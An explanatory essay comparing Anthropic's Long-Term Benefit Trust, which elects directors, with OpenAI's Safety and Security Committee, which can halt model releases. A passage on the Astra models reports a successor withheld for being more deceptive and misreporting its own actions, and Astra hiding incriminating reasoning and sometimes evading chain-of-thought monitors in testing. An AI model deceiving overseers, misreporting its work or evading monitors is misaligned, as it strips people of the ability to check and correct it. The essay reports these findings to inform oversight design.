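# Choosing an AI company's directors or holding a veto over its releases: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the alternatives

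## Who decides whether an AI model is released

Companies that build advanced AI models largely decide for themselves when to release them to the public. Two of the leading companies have set up bodies, with different powers, to keep these decisions in line with a stated mission. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), which has up to five trustees who hold no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its directors. With one exception, the trustees leave it to those directors to judge each model. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has the Safety and Security Committee (the Committee), a group of directors that oversees safety and can hold back a release.

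A launch means making a model available outside the company, to the public or to selected customers. Training and internal use come before it.

### What a board does and who chooses it

A corporation's board of directors picks the chief executive and the other senior leaders, who hire and manage everyone else. Directors do not run the company from day to day, but they can overrule or replace the people who do.

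Stockholders normally elect the directors, may remove them, and may sue them for failing in their duties. When Anthropic introduced the Trust, it pointed out that only stockholders have these rights and that companies often pay directors in shares, so the main pressures on a board all favour stockholders' financial interests. Customers, workers and suppliers can at least bargain with a company over price and terms, but the general public has no contract with it and cannot charge it for harm. Economists call harm to people who never agreed to the deal an externality. Anthropic argued that AI may produce externalities of unprecedented size and that the ordinary rules of corporate governance would serve the public worse as these externalities grew.

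Boards delegate some of their work to committees, which are small groups of directors that each handle one subject, such as audit or nominations. Depending on its powers, a committee either reports back to the full board or makes decisions itself. OpenAI's Committee is a board committee of this type, whereas Anthropic's trustees work from outside the board whose members they elect.

Both companies are also public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors have to weigh more than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with US regulators in October before selling shares to the public, states that its directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of those whom its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue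 humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain how this differs from an ordinary corporation. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong owner for a public forum, his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that rejecting it would have breached their duty to stockholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations.

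By the same reasoning, the directors of an AI company with this status can postpone a profitable launch on safety grounds without wronging its stockholders, though they may not choose to. Anthropic wrote that it added the Trust because this status permits directors to consider the public but does not make them answerable to it.

### From finished training to launch

When a company finishes training a model markedly more capable than its last, its own engineers will probably want to use it before anyone else does, and letting them do so already carries risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), one of the periodic documents in which the company sets out the dangers of its models and why it is going ahead, has a section on the review that precedes internal use. An outside body that can veto only launches cannot block internal use.

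Staff then test whether the model can do dangerous things, outside testers try to make it misbehave (red teaming), and engineers add safeguards where the results show they are needed. An outside body can set the pass mark in advance or insist on seeing the results. OpenAI gave the Committee both roles in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The Committee was to approve a framework with defined success criteria for launches, and company leaders were to brief it on the safety evaluations of major releases.

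Somebody then has to use the test results to recommend launching the model, launching it with restrictions, or testing it further. This step gets little attention and probably deserves more. Directors and outside bodies seldom have test results of their own, so they learn most of what they know about a model from the people who wrote the recommendation.

The recommendation goes to the chief executive and other senior managers, who make the first real decision. A minor update probably goes no further, but a major launch may go on to the board. Anthropic expected its board to make the important decisions on the way to very powerful AI. One example it gave was deploying a particular system, where directors might weigh the public's interests against those of stockholders. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School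 described a possible dispute in which the company has a super-advanced model and must decide whether it is safe enough or whether to wait a couple of months and run more tests. Legal experts told NPR that the demands of being a public company may cloud such decisions, because a delay can hurt the share price.

An outside body with a vote on the launch can use it at this stage. A body that elects directors has already exerted most of its influence by choosing, months or years earlier, the directors who now take part in the decision.

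Oversight can continue after a model is released. OpenAI said that the Committee would receive reports on how the company monitors released models. A body with the right to remove directors can dismiss those who made a bad decision, which changes who judges later models but does not undo the release.

### Appointment power

Appointment power is the right to elect and remove some or all of a company's directors, but not to vote on their decisions. The Trust holds this power through Anthropic's Class T stock, which carries no economic rights.

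Anthropic's board has seven seats. NPR reported that the Trust appoints four of the directors and that the founders effectively control the choice of the other three. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the Trust elects three directors outright and nominates a fourth, but it can install or remove the fourth only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also described one of the seats as trickier than the others. If HeadTopics is right, the Trust can replace three directors at will, one short of a majority.

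If the trustees learn of a coming launch they consider unsafe, they can advise against it. Anthropic describes the Trust as having two functions, selecting directors and advising the board and leadership. The trustees' stock does not let them order a delay. If their advice fails, they can remove directors and elect others, and the new directors can tell the chief executive to wait if they can gather four votes on the board of seven. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, also says that the Trust appoints and advises, while the directors remain in charge of strategy.

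All of this depends on the trustees knowing about the launch. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside lawyers who helped design the arrangement, the trustees receive advance notice of certain key board actions that may materially affect the company's business or organisation. They may also request any information reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, although the company can withhold confidential customer information and refuse requests that would cost far more than they are worth. Neither these lawyers nor Anthropic named a model launch among the actions that trigger notice, so the trustees may not hear about a launch unless they know to ask, though they have a good claim to an answer if they do.

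### Release veto

A release veto is the right to stop or delay the launch of a particular model. It can be either a required approval, without which no launch happens, or a power to halt a launch that would otherwise go ahead.

The difference between requiring a body's approval and giving it only a power to halt releases matters when the body cannot reach a decision. Suppose a body of five acts by majority, one member is absent, and the other four split two against two. The company must hold the model back if it needs the body's approval, but can release it if the body has only a power to halt.

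The two forms also give the company different reasons to share what it knows. Managers who need the body's approval for a release have to give it enough evidence to approve, but if the body can only halt a release, they may do better by telling it little, unless a rule requires them to report. The usefulness of a power to halt therefore depends largely on how well the company briefs the body that holds it.

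In its 2024 update, OpenAI wrote that the Committee would, "along with the full board," oversee launches, with the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. That wording left it unclear whether the Committee could delay a release against the wishes of the other directors. It has since become a committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints and can remove the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company, and it can require a halt to a release. In the update, OpenAI reported only one use of the Committee's oversight, a review of the criteria for judging whether the o1 model was fit to launch and of the results of the model's safety evaluations, and mentioned no delay.

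Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company plans to handle catastrophic risk. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy calls for approval from both the board and the Trust if a decision to go ahead with development and deployment rests partly on the argument that a model, though dangerous in absolute terms, adds little to the risk rivals' models already pose. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* gives a looser description, of veto points for senior executives, the board and the Trust on big advances in capability.

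So the Trust does more than elect directors, at least on paper. But its approval right comes from a policy that Anthropic can revise, while its right to elect directors comes from the stock it holds. Anthropic has revised the policy since GovAI described it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and the August Risk Report lists changes to governance and review among the recent amendments. It is therefore safest to attribute the approval right only to version 3.0.

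### Speed, accountability and resistance to capture

Speed is how long a body takes to change a launch after somebody in the company finds a danger, including the time the news takes to reach the body. If the dispute is over a couple of months of extra testing, as in Tallarita's example, a power that takes three months to work is no use.

Accountability concerns who must answer for a launch, to whom, and with what consequence: removal, a lawsuit, or at least a public explanation. It applies to the overseers as much as to the directors. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so they answer mainly to one another. The Trust also comments publicly at the end of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series.

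An oversight body is captured when it serves those it is meant to check. A company can capture one by selecting friendly members, making them depend on it for information or resources, pressuring them, or changing the rules they work under. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees, which is a reason to examine their selection but does not show that the board captured them.

Accountability and resistance to capture conflict to some extent. If the company or its stockholders can easily remove an overseer, the overseer has to answer to them, but they can also pressure it more easily.

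The table compares the Trust and the Committee with an ordinary stockholder, someone who bought Class A shares when Anthropic listed. Anthropic (2026) announced that the share sale closed on 20 November 2026. Each Class A share has one vote, but together they have 49.9% of the votes on general matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A single share, which the seven founders hold through their own company, has the other 50.1%. The founders can therefore outvote all other stockholders combined on the three board seats that the Trust does not fill.

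| | May elect | Must approve | May halt | Has a right to be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Trust | Four of Anthropic's seven directors, one of them apparently only with the nominating committee's consent | A decision to go ahead that rests partly on marginal risk (Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0) | Nothing | Certain major board actions, in advance; other information on request, with exceptions |
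| The Committee | Nobody; the OpenAI Foundation appoints the for-profit company's directors | OpenAI's safety framework for launches, though not each launch | A release | Safety evaluations of major releases; monitoring after release |
| An ordinary Anthropic stockholder | The other three directors, with a minority of the votes | No launch | Nothing | What the company discloses to all investors |

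## The case for choosing directors and leaving launches to them

A company's board appoints the chief executive, approves the largest contracts and settles disputes that managers cannot, so whoever elects the directors has some influence over all these decisions. Anthropic and the lawyers who designed the Trust base their case on this influence. Anthropic described the Trust as "a different kind of stockholder", one that elects directors who should give the public more weight. The board then runs the company as before, and no second body has to review its launches.

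The trustees can pick directors who already take catastrophic risk seriously and would ask for more tests even if nobody could remove them. They can also dismiss a director, which gives anyone who wants to keep a seat some reason to listen to them. Selection probably matters more at Anthropic, because the directors the Trust has chosen include the chief executive of Novartis and a co-founder of Netflix, who hardly need the seat for income or reputation. The threat of removal is unlikely to influence them much, though Anthropic's managers would find them just as hard to pressure.

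Anthropic introduced the Trust as an experiment and said it was not ready to recommend the design to others. Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that considers Anthropic's structure a better model than OpenAI's, though not because Anthropic has solved the tension between mission and investors.

### A trust without beneficiaries

Anthropic's Trust is a purpose trust, a form allowed by Delaware law, whose trustees pursue a stated aim. It has no beneficiaries, the people for whom an ordinary trust holds property and who can sue its trustees for mismanaging it. Morley and colleagues explain that the Trust's aim mirrors the company's own. The trustees must use their powers so that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and with the interests of the people its conduct affects. They therefore cannot disregard stockholders, even though they own nothing in the company themselves.

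A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who can sue to enforce it, so someone else needs the right to do so. The Trust's founding agreement gives that right to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, but not to members of the public, for whose benefit Anthropic created the Trust.

The voting trustees come from fields such as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The Trust also has an administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution whose narrow duties are meant to keep the Trust under Delaware's courts and law. Anthropic's lawyers kept the voting trustees' terms to one year so that the trustees would have to reconsider one another often. Before the sitting trustees elect a successor, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. The lawyers present this consultation as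 a form of accountability. It also lets the people under oversight comment on who will oversee them, though they have no vote.

The Trust's power over the board comes from Class T stock, which Anthropic created by amending its corporate charter when it closed a funding round in May 2023. The stock originally carried a very small financial claim but no longer does, so the trustees gain nothing from the stock when a successful launch raises the share price.

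Anthropic has also planned for the stock ending up with someone who does not share its mission. The directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL.

The charter gives the Class T stock the right to advance notice of major board actions, while the right to request information comes from a separate agreement between the trustees and the company. The same amendment rules protect both rights, and Anthropic's managers cannot withdraw either on their own, which makes them more secure than the approval right in version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Neither is permanent, because a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

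### From one director of five to four of seven

Before the Trust existed, Anthropic's 2021 investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which was not due to elect a director until 2023. In the meantime, the company looked for weaknesses in the legal structure and considered candidates.

The Trust gained its power in steps, electing one of the five directors at first, then two, and finally three. Anthropic said it went slowly because it wanted to be able to correct an untested structure. It also suspected that a young company works best with few parties to consult, and that checks matter more once the company has large effects on society.

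A comment under *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the charter's rule that the final step would come on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever was earlier. The company met the fundraising condition first. Time, which reviewed the incorporation documents in 2024, reported that the Trust's share would rise to two directors in July of that year and to three in November, so the board must have made its determination in about March.

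In May 2024 the Trust elected its first director, Jay Kreps, the co-founder and chief executive of the data company Confluent. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House, joined within the next two years. The fourth director it chose was Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. Anthropic wrote that his appointment gave Trust-chosen directors a majority, and Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, dates that announcement to 14 April 2026. The board had seven members by then, and the other three were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, Daniela Amodei, the president, and Yasmin Razavi. The Trust got its majority almost a year and a half after it gained the right to one.

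The share sale did not change these numbers. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported on the first day of trading, 19 November 2026, that the Trust's one Class T share elects four of the seven directors. Libnanews' *Anthropic closes its first session at $97.17* explains that the founders' majority of the general votes does not extend to these four seats.

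The nominating committee's apparent say over one of the four seats remains a weak point. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* quotes the filing as stating that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove these directors, which leaves room for such an exception. Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic executive, sits on the committee and so apparently has a say over one of the Trust's seats. She can sit on it because Nasdaq exempts "controlled companies" from its usual requirement for an independent nominating committee, and Anthropic counts as controlled because of the Trust's power over its board.

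### The directors the Trust has chosen

If the trustees influence launches mainly by choosing directors, their choices are the best available evidence of how well the arrangement works. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the Trust, said its role is to appoint directors who will responsibly balance the company's commitments to stockholders and to its mission. thezvi concluded from the filing that the Trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The list of directors partly supports him, since all four made their names in business or government and none is known chiefly for work on AI risk.

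Narasimhan's background is the most relevant to launches. Anthropic's announcement credits him with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he has probably seen promising products held back until the trials were good enough. But a regulator has to approve a medicine before anyone can sell it, so he learned about safe launches in an industry where an outside body holds a veto over releases.

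He and Liddell are the two members of the board's safety and risk committee, according to the Reuters report. A small committee can spend far longer on a model's test results than a full board can, and this one includes no executives. The other directors would find it hard to ignore two well-informed colleagues who both opposed a launch.

Reuters lists the committee's members but does not mention a power to stop a launch, which OpenAI's Committee has, so it is safest to assume that Anthropic's committee examines and advises. If Narasimhan and Liddell wanted to delay a model against the chief executive's wishes, they would need two more votes on the full board.

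### What the trustees cannot do

The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)*) that the Trust "could not remove the CEO or President", or any other employee, even once it had chosen a majority of the board. NDTV Profit found no direct power of dismissal in the 2026 filing either.

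The directors can dismiss Dario Amodei. If the trustees lost confidence in him, they would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace the ones who disagreed. A motion to dismiss him would then need four votes. If he and his sister both voted against it, four of the other five directors would have to support it. The trustees can bring about a dismissal this way, but each step depends on somebody else's judgment.

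They also have no authority to order a safety test, set a budget or tell an engineer to switch a model off. Anthropic did not expect them to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. Some outsiders doubt that the Trust can do even what Anthropic describes. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, another LessWrong post, raises the possibility that its legal terms leave it no real power.

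The arrangement's designers intended most of these limits. They wanted the trustees to shape the board and then not interfere with it, and they can point to several advantages of this approach.

### Decisions that come before a launch

By the time a company is ready to launch a model, it has already decided how large a model to train, how to guard it against theft, what staff may use it for, and how much revenue the model needs to bring in. Directors can take part in all of these decisions, which a release veto doesn't cover.

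A veto over a dangerous model's release, for example, does little good if spies steal the model. Directors can press for better security by approving money for it or by replacing an executive who neglects it. Anthropic said the Trust was meant to ensure that the company's leaders had reason to put safety measures ahead of being first to market, including security strong enough to withstand a nation-state and careful evaluation of future models for catastrophic risk.

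A veto over releases would not cover models used only inside the company. thezvi reads the filing as making "closing the loop", the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, the core of Anthropic's business plan. Much of that work can happen with models that nobody outside the company has seen. A director who is worried about it can raise it at the next board meeting.

Anthropic's finances also affect how hard it is to delay a model. According to The Tech Portal, the company has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all of them for computing and infrastructure, and $69.8 billion of this is due within twelve months. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, which would come to about $68 billion over a full year, slightly less than the coming year's commitments. Anthropic also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end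 of September, so postponing one model by a couple of months would not ruin it. But commitments this large make every delay more expensive, and directors can question them before anybody signs. A body that saw only finished models would have to withstand the pressure to release them without having had any say over the commitments that created it.

The breadth of the board's work is a strong argument against relying on a release veto alone, but a weaker one for leaving launches entirely to the board, because a company could let one body elect the directors and still require separate approval for launches. Trustees who elect directors may also have a slight influence on many decisions and still fail to stop the launch that worries them most.

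### One board in charge

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that stability was a key aim and that the founders did not want their company to fall apart. Investors and customers had reason to ask about Anthropic's stability after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive and rehired him within days. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, assured them that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic, but Hadfield said she could imagine it.

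Anthropic's differences from the OpenAI of 2023 partly support Israel's argument. OpenAI's directors then had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, as Time explained. Anthropic's directors have duties to stockholders, who elect some of them. A majority chosen by the Trust has to serve on the board with the chief executive and hear what a delay would cost before voting for one.

Leaving launches to the board also gives the company one final answer. If a second body had to agree, the two could disagree about a model, and staff and customers would have to wait while they argued. The trustees are unlikely to act rashly over a single launch because their remedy is to find and elect new directors. Once most of Anthropic's founders have left and their special stock has gone, the board will divide into three groups with three-year terms. This will add continuity, since elections will replace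 only part of the board at a time.

Morley and colleagues report that Anthropic's founders think the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. Much of the argument for stability depends on this belief. If it is true, a structure that frightened investors away would also weaken the company's safety work. But the belief is convenient for a company that wants to grow, which is a reason to be careful with it.

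The share sale offers some evidence that appointment power did not deter investors. They knew from the prospectus that a trust with no financial stake would choose most of the directors, yet Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the range of $70 to $78 that it had set a week earlier, and raised $81.3 billion. The sale does not show how investors would have reacted to a trust that could also veto launches, because Anthropic did not offer them one.

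However, stability also makes a company hard to stop. If trustees learned on a Monday that a dangerous model would be released that Friday, they would probably want a faster way to intervene than electing new directors.

### What directors know

Israel told Time that there is a clear economic advantage in having the best model on the market early, but that the longer researchers can test a model after training, the more confident they can be that it is safe. Judging when a model has been tested enough requires understanding the test results, what rivals are about to release, what customers expect and how well the safeguards work.

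Directors are better placed than trustees to know all this. Two of Anthropic's seven directors run the company, and the others question them at board meetings and approve their plans. Apart from their role in Risk Reports, the trustees depend on notice of certain board actions and answers to their requests. They also have other work. The first group included the heads of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Trustees who had to vote on a launch at short notice might miss a flaw and approve it, or block it because they could not rule out a flaw.

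But the directors' advantage is smaller than it appears. Narasimhan also has another company to run, and like the trustees, he learns about a model mostly from the people who built it. The trustees could ask for the same briefing. They already have a right to request information and resources, and the resources could presumably include help from technical staff.

The argument also applies only to a veto held outside the board. Anthropic could give its own safety and risk committee the power that OpenAI's Committee has, without losing any of the advantages directors have in access to information.

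### When a Trust-chosen director disagrees with the trustees

In corporate law, directors generally owe their duties to the company and its stockholders as a whole, no matter who elected them, and they have to use their own judgment. A director whom the Trust elects is therefore not its delegate. If a director voted to delay a launch only because the trustees asked, a court might well find fault with the vote. The trustees could elect four directors, urge all four to hold back a model, and still see two of them vote to release it.

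Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation removes part of the difficulty by letting a director vote for delay on safety grounds. Israel told Time that stockholders would find it harder to sue a board for putting safety ahead of profit. He also called the status "a flexibility, not a mandate", and he knew of no way for the public to sue directors who did too little for the mission. A director who votes to launch therefore faces little legal risk from the public.

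The trustees and the directors also have to apply nearly the same standard, so they should seldom disagree about whose interests count. A trustee and a director may still disagree about the facts. One may read test results as a warning and the other as a sign that the safeguards are working, and in that case the director has the vote.

The trustees could respond by removing the director. According to TheWrap's article, directors will not easily forget who nominated them and why, and the possibility of removal may help remind them. But any replacement would owe the same duties and have the same freedom, and good candidates might hesitate to take the seat if the trustees had dismissed someone for one honest vote. The threat is probably more credible against a director who sides with management year after year than against one who does so once.

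Anthropic's designers can reasonably answer that they wanted the directors to be independent. If Trust-chosen directors voted as the trustees told them, the trustees would be running the company through intermediaries while knowing less about it than the directors do. The case for appointment power depends on directors who share the trustees' concern about catastrophic risk and make up their own minds. Anyone making that case also has to accept that these directors will sometimes approve a launch that the trustees would have stopped.

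### How much influence is lost in a vote

An example with assumed numbers shows roughly how much difference this makes. Suppose a model is too dangerous to launch and the board votes on whether to halt it. Each of the four Trust-chosen directors votes to halt with probability 0.8, and each of the other three with probability 0.2. The votes are independent, so knowing one director's vote doesn't help predict another's. A halt needs four votes out of seven.

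All four Trust-chosen directors vote to halt in about 41% of cases, and their four votes are enough to halt the model. In another 41%, exactly three of them vote to halt. At least one of the other three directors joins them 49% of the time, which adds 20 percentage points. If only two of the four vote to halt, they need two of the other three, and they get them so rarely that these cases add less than two points. In total, the board halts the model about 63% of the time.

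The table gives the result for other groups of voters.

| Who votes | Votes needed | Chance of a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Seven directors at 0.2 | 4 of 7 | 3% |
| Three directors at 0.8 and four at 0.2 | 4 of 7 | 37% |
| Four directors at 0.8 and three at 0.2 | 4 of 7 | 63% |
| Five directors at 0.8 and two at 0.2 | 4 of 7 | 81% |
| Five trustees at 0.8 | 3 of 5 | 94% |

On these numbers, choosing four directors has a very large effect, since a board without any Trust-chosen directors would almost never halt the launch. The fourth seat alone raises the chance of a halt by about 25 points, so it matters whether the trustees control that seat or need the nominating committee's consent to fill it. But if the trustees voted on the launch themselves, they would halt it far more often than the board does, mainly because they would not have to outvote three directors who usually vote the other way.

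The gap between 63% and 94% depends heavily on the assumptions. When we give each trustee a 0.8 probability of voting to halt, we assume that the trustees understand the danger as well as the directors they chose. If they knew less, and each voted to halt with probability 0.6, they would stop the model about 68% of the time, hardly more often than the board would.

Independence matters just as much. Directors who hear the same briefing and talk to one another beforehand will tend to vote alike. If the four Trust-chosen directors always voted as a bloc, and the bloc chose to halt the model with probability 0.8, the board would halt it 80% of the time. Five trustees voting as a bloc with the same probability would also halt it 80% of the time, so it would make no difference which group held the vote.

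The example leaves out safe models. A body that is quicker to halt dangerous models will probably also hold back more harmless ones, and a full comparison would have to count those too.

It also assumes that the board votes at all. Anthropic expects its board to make such decisions, but that is weaker than a rule requiring a vote on every major launch. If managers brought only half of the dangerous launches to the board, a board that halts 63% of those it sees would stop about 31% of all dangerous launches. Any Trust-chosen director who heard about the other launches in time could ask for a vote on them.

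## The case for a body that can stop a launch

A company can launch a dangerous model even when safety-minded directors hold four of its board's seven seats, because one of the four might vote for the launch or nobody might ask for a vote. A release veto addresses both problems because it applies to each major model and does not depend on how the directors vote.

### Checking the model itself

The danger comes from particular models, and two models from one company can differ greatly. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026, OpenAI called the model its most aligned to date because it was far more likely than its predecessor to respect the limits people set for it. By the end of the month, OpenAI had decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* cites reports that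 the new version was more deceptive than earlier ones and did not always tell people what it had or hadn't done. Much the same people ran OpenAI on both dates, so anyone judging the two models by the company's directors would have expected little difference.

A model can also be safer than its predecessor in one respect and more dangerous in another. When OpenAI tested whether its models could be tricked into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was harder to monitor. Companies look for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra had more control over its chain of thought than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it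 sometimes succeeded.

Somebody had to decide whether the better refusals made up for the weaker monitoring. A body that reviews each model can consider this trade-off, but people choosing directors a year earlier could not have, because nobody had the test results yet.

A veto also applies at the last point when the company can prevent all the harm from a release. If OpenAI launches a model by mistake, it can switch the model off on its own servers, but it cannot undo a break-in that someone has already carried out with the model's help. During one evaluation, Astra found and used two previously unknown security flaws. An attacker with full access to such a model might need only a few days.

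In the earlier example, trustees who voted on a launch themselves stopped a dangerous model more often than the board did, mainly because they did not have to persuade the board.

A few people should be able to block a launch, even if they could not block a new office lease, because releasing a dangerous model is worse than holding back a harmless one. Suppose it does nine times as much harm. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected harm is 9*p* from releasing it and 1 − *p* from waiting, so the company should wait whenever *p* is above 10%. Under majority voting, four directors who see no problem can outvote three who have found something alarming, although three alarmed directors out of seven would probably put the risk well above 10%.

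By the same arithmetic, however, a body that stops models at a 10% risk will mostly stop harmless ones, and customers will wait longer for them. That delay is reasonable for the few launches that could end in catastrophe, but not for routine updates, where a mistake does little harm and the company can correct it the next day.

### From an advisory group to an independent committee

The Committee at OpenAI began with no veto and could only make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI (2024) announced on 28 May 2024 that its board had formed the group under Bret Taylor, the board's chair. The other members were the directors Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive, and five senior employees, including the chief scientist and the head of security. The Committee's first task was to spend 90 days reviewing the company's safety processes.

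Six of these nine members worked for OpenAI, so the people under review outnumbered the outsiders. The timing also invited suspicion, because Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike had left the company earlier that month, and Leike had accused it of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". Fortune (2024) said that Altman's place on the Committee could attract scrutiny after this criticism.

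Over the summer, OpenAI's board added two members from outside the company. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon and studies how to make AI models robust, joined later, while Altman was still a member.

On 16 September 2024, OpenAI announced that the Committee would become an independent oversight committee chaired by Kolter. The only other members it listed were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, so Altman, Taylor and the five employees were no longer on it. The Committee also gained the authority to delay a release, though OpenAI said the Committee would exercise it together with the full board.

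Within four months, OpenAI had replaced an advisory group of mostly insiders with a small committee of outside directors who had a say over launches. But OpenAI made this change by its own decision, and the same board could have reversed it. The agreements of the following year made a reversal harder.

### What OpenAI agreed with California and Delaware

Because a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's for-profit business, OpenAI needed to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, to reorganise the business as a public benefit corporation. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After a review of more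 than a year, both attorneys general agreed not to object to a revised plan, on conditions, several of which concerned the Committee.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (27 October 2025) has the fullest wording. It requires the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit company to sign a contract that gives the Committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. If a launch counts as such an action, the company cannot go ahead while the Committee is undecided.

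It is uncertain whether every major launch counts. The right has to be "consistent with current practice", meaning practice before the reorganisation, but outsiders knew little about that, and OpenAI has not published the contract. The company could read the clause as covering each model or only its general safety procedures.

The clause on halting releases is clearer. The Committee can require measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model meets the company's own standards for release. The clause gives this authority to the Committee without mentioning the full board, which removes the doubt created by OpenAI's 2024 wording. The Committee can also ask for less than a halt, such as offering a risky capability only to selected customers.

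The freedom to go beyond the company's standards is useful because standards go out of date. OpenAI decides whether a model is safe to release under its Preparedness Framework, which sorts dangerous capabilities into levels and calls for safeguards at each. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and campaigners critical of OpenAI's restructuring, complains that the company had not updated the framework since April 2025. OpenAI was supposed to update it before any model reached the highest level, Critical, but it classified Astra as Critical without having written down the safeguards such a model needs. The report calls Astra's protections improvised. If so, a committee limited to the written rules would have had little to apply, but one with discretion could still have asked whether those protections were good enough.

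The agreements also separate the Committee's chair from the business. He sits on the Foundation's board but "will not be a director on the PBC Board", which governs the for-profit public benefit corporation (PBC). That board approves the company's plans and budgets, so a chair who served on it could later have to judge a launch plan he had voted for. He has no vote on the PBC board, but he may attend all meetings of the board and its committees, and he receives all the information its directors regularly get.

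Another clause requires directors of the for-profit company and members of the Committee to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. Anthropic's directors, by contrast, have to balance stockholders' financial interests against the public's interests.

If a director in the earlier arithmetic also counts lost sales, holding back a harmless model might do three units of harm instead of one, while releasing a dangerous one still does nine. The director should then wait only if the risk is above 25%. This director would release a model with a 15% chance of being dangerous, but a director who ignored sales would hold it back. OpenAI's directors can still count the good that a model would do for the public, such as helping defenders find security flaws, because that is part of the mission.

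### Members who sit on both boards

The separation applies only to the chair. In November 2025, every member of the four-person Committee except Kolter also sat on the for-profit board (O'Brien, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, 2025). These three might have to review a launch they had already supported as for-profit directors. The agreements require such directors to have annual training on their duties on each board. OpenAI also promised that within a year at least one more Foundation director would not sit on the for-profit board.

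Paul Christiano joined the Committee on 9 September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation announced that he would be a director of the Foundation and only a non-voting observer on the for-profit board. The Foundation's account is the better authority. His appointment appears to meet Delaware's condition, which calls for two Foundation directors without seats on the for-profit board. California's version refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair, which, read strictly, could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025.

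Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgments of a model's answers to improve it. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and worked on testing advanced models for the US government. He was one of Anthropic's first trustees, so he has served on both a body that elects directors and one that can stop a launch.

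Christiano is unlikely to treat the Committee's reviews as routine. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, though he stressed that these were subjective estimates. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. But he wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the Committee's other members took the problem.

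If the other members have not changed, three of the five still sit on both boards. OpenAI has not published the Committee's voting rule, but under simple majority voting, Kolter and Christiano would need a vote from at least one of those three to stop a launch.

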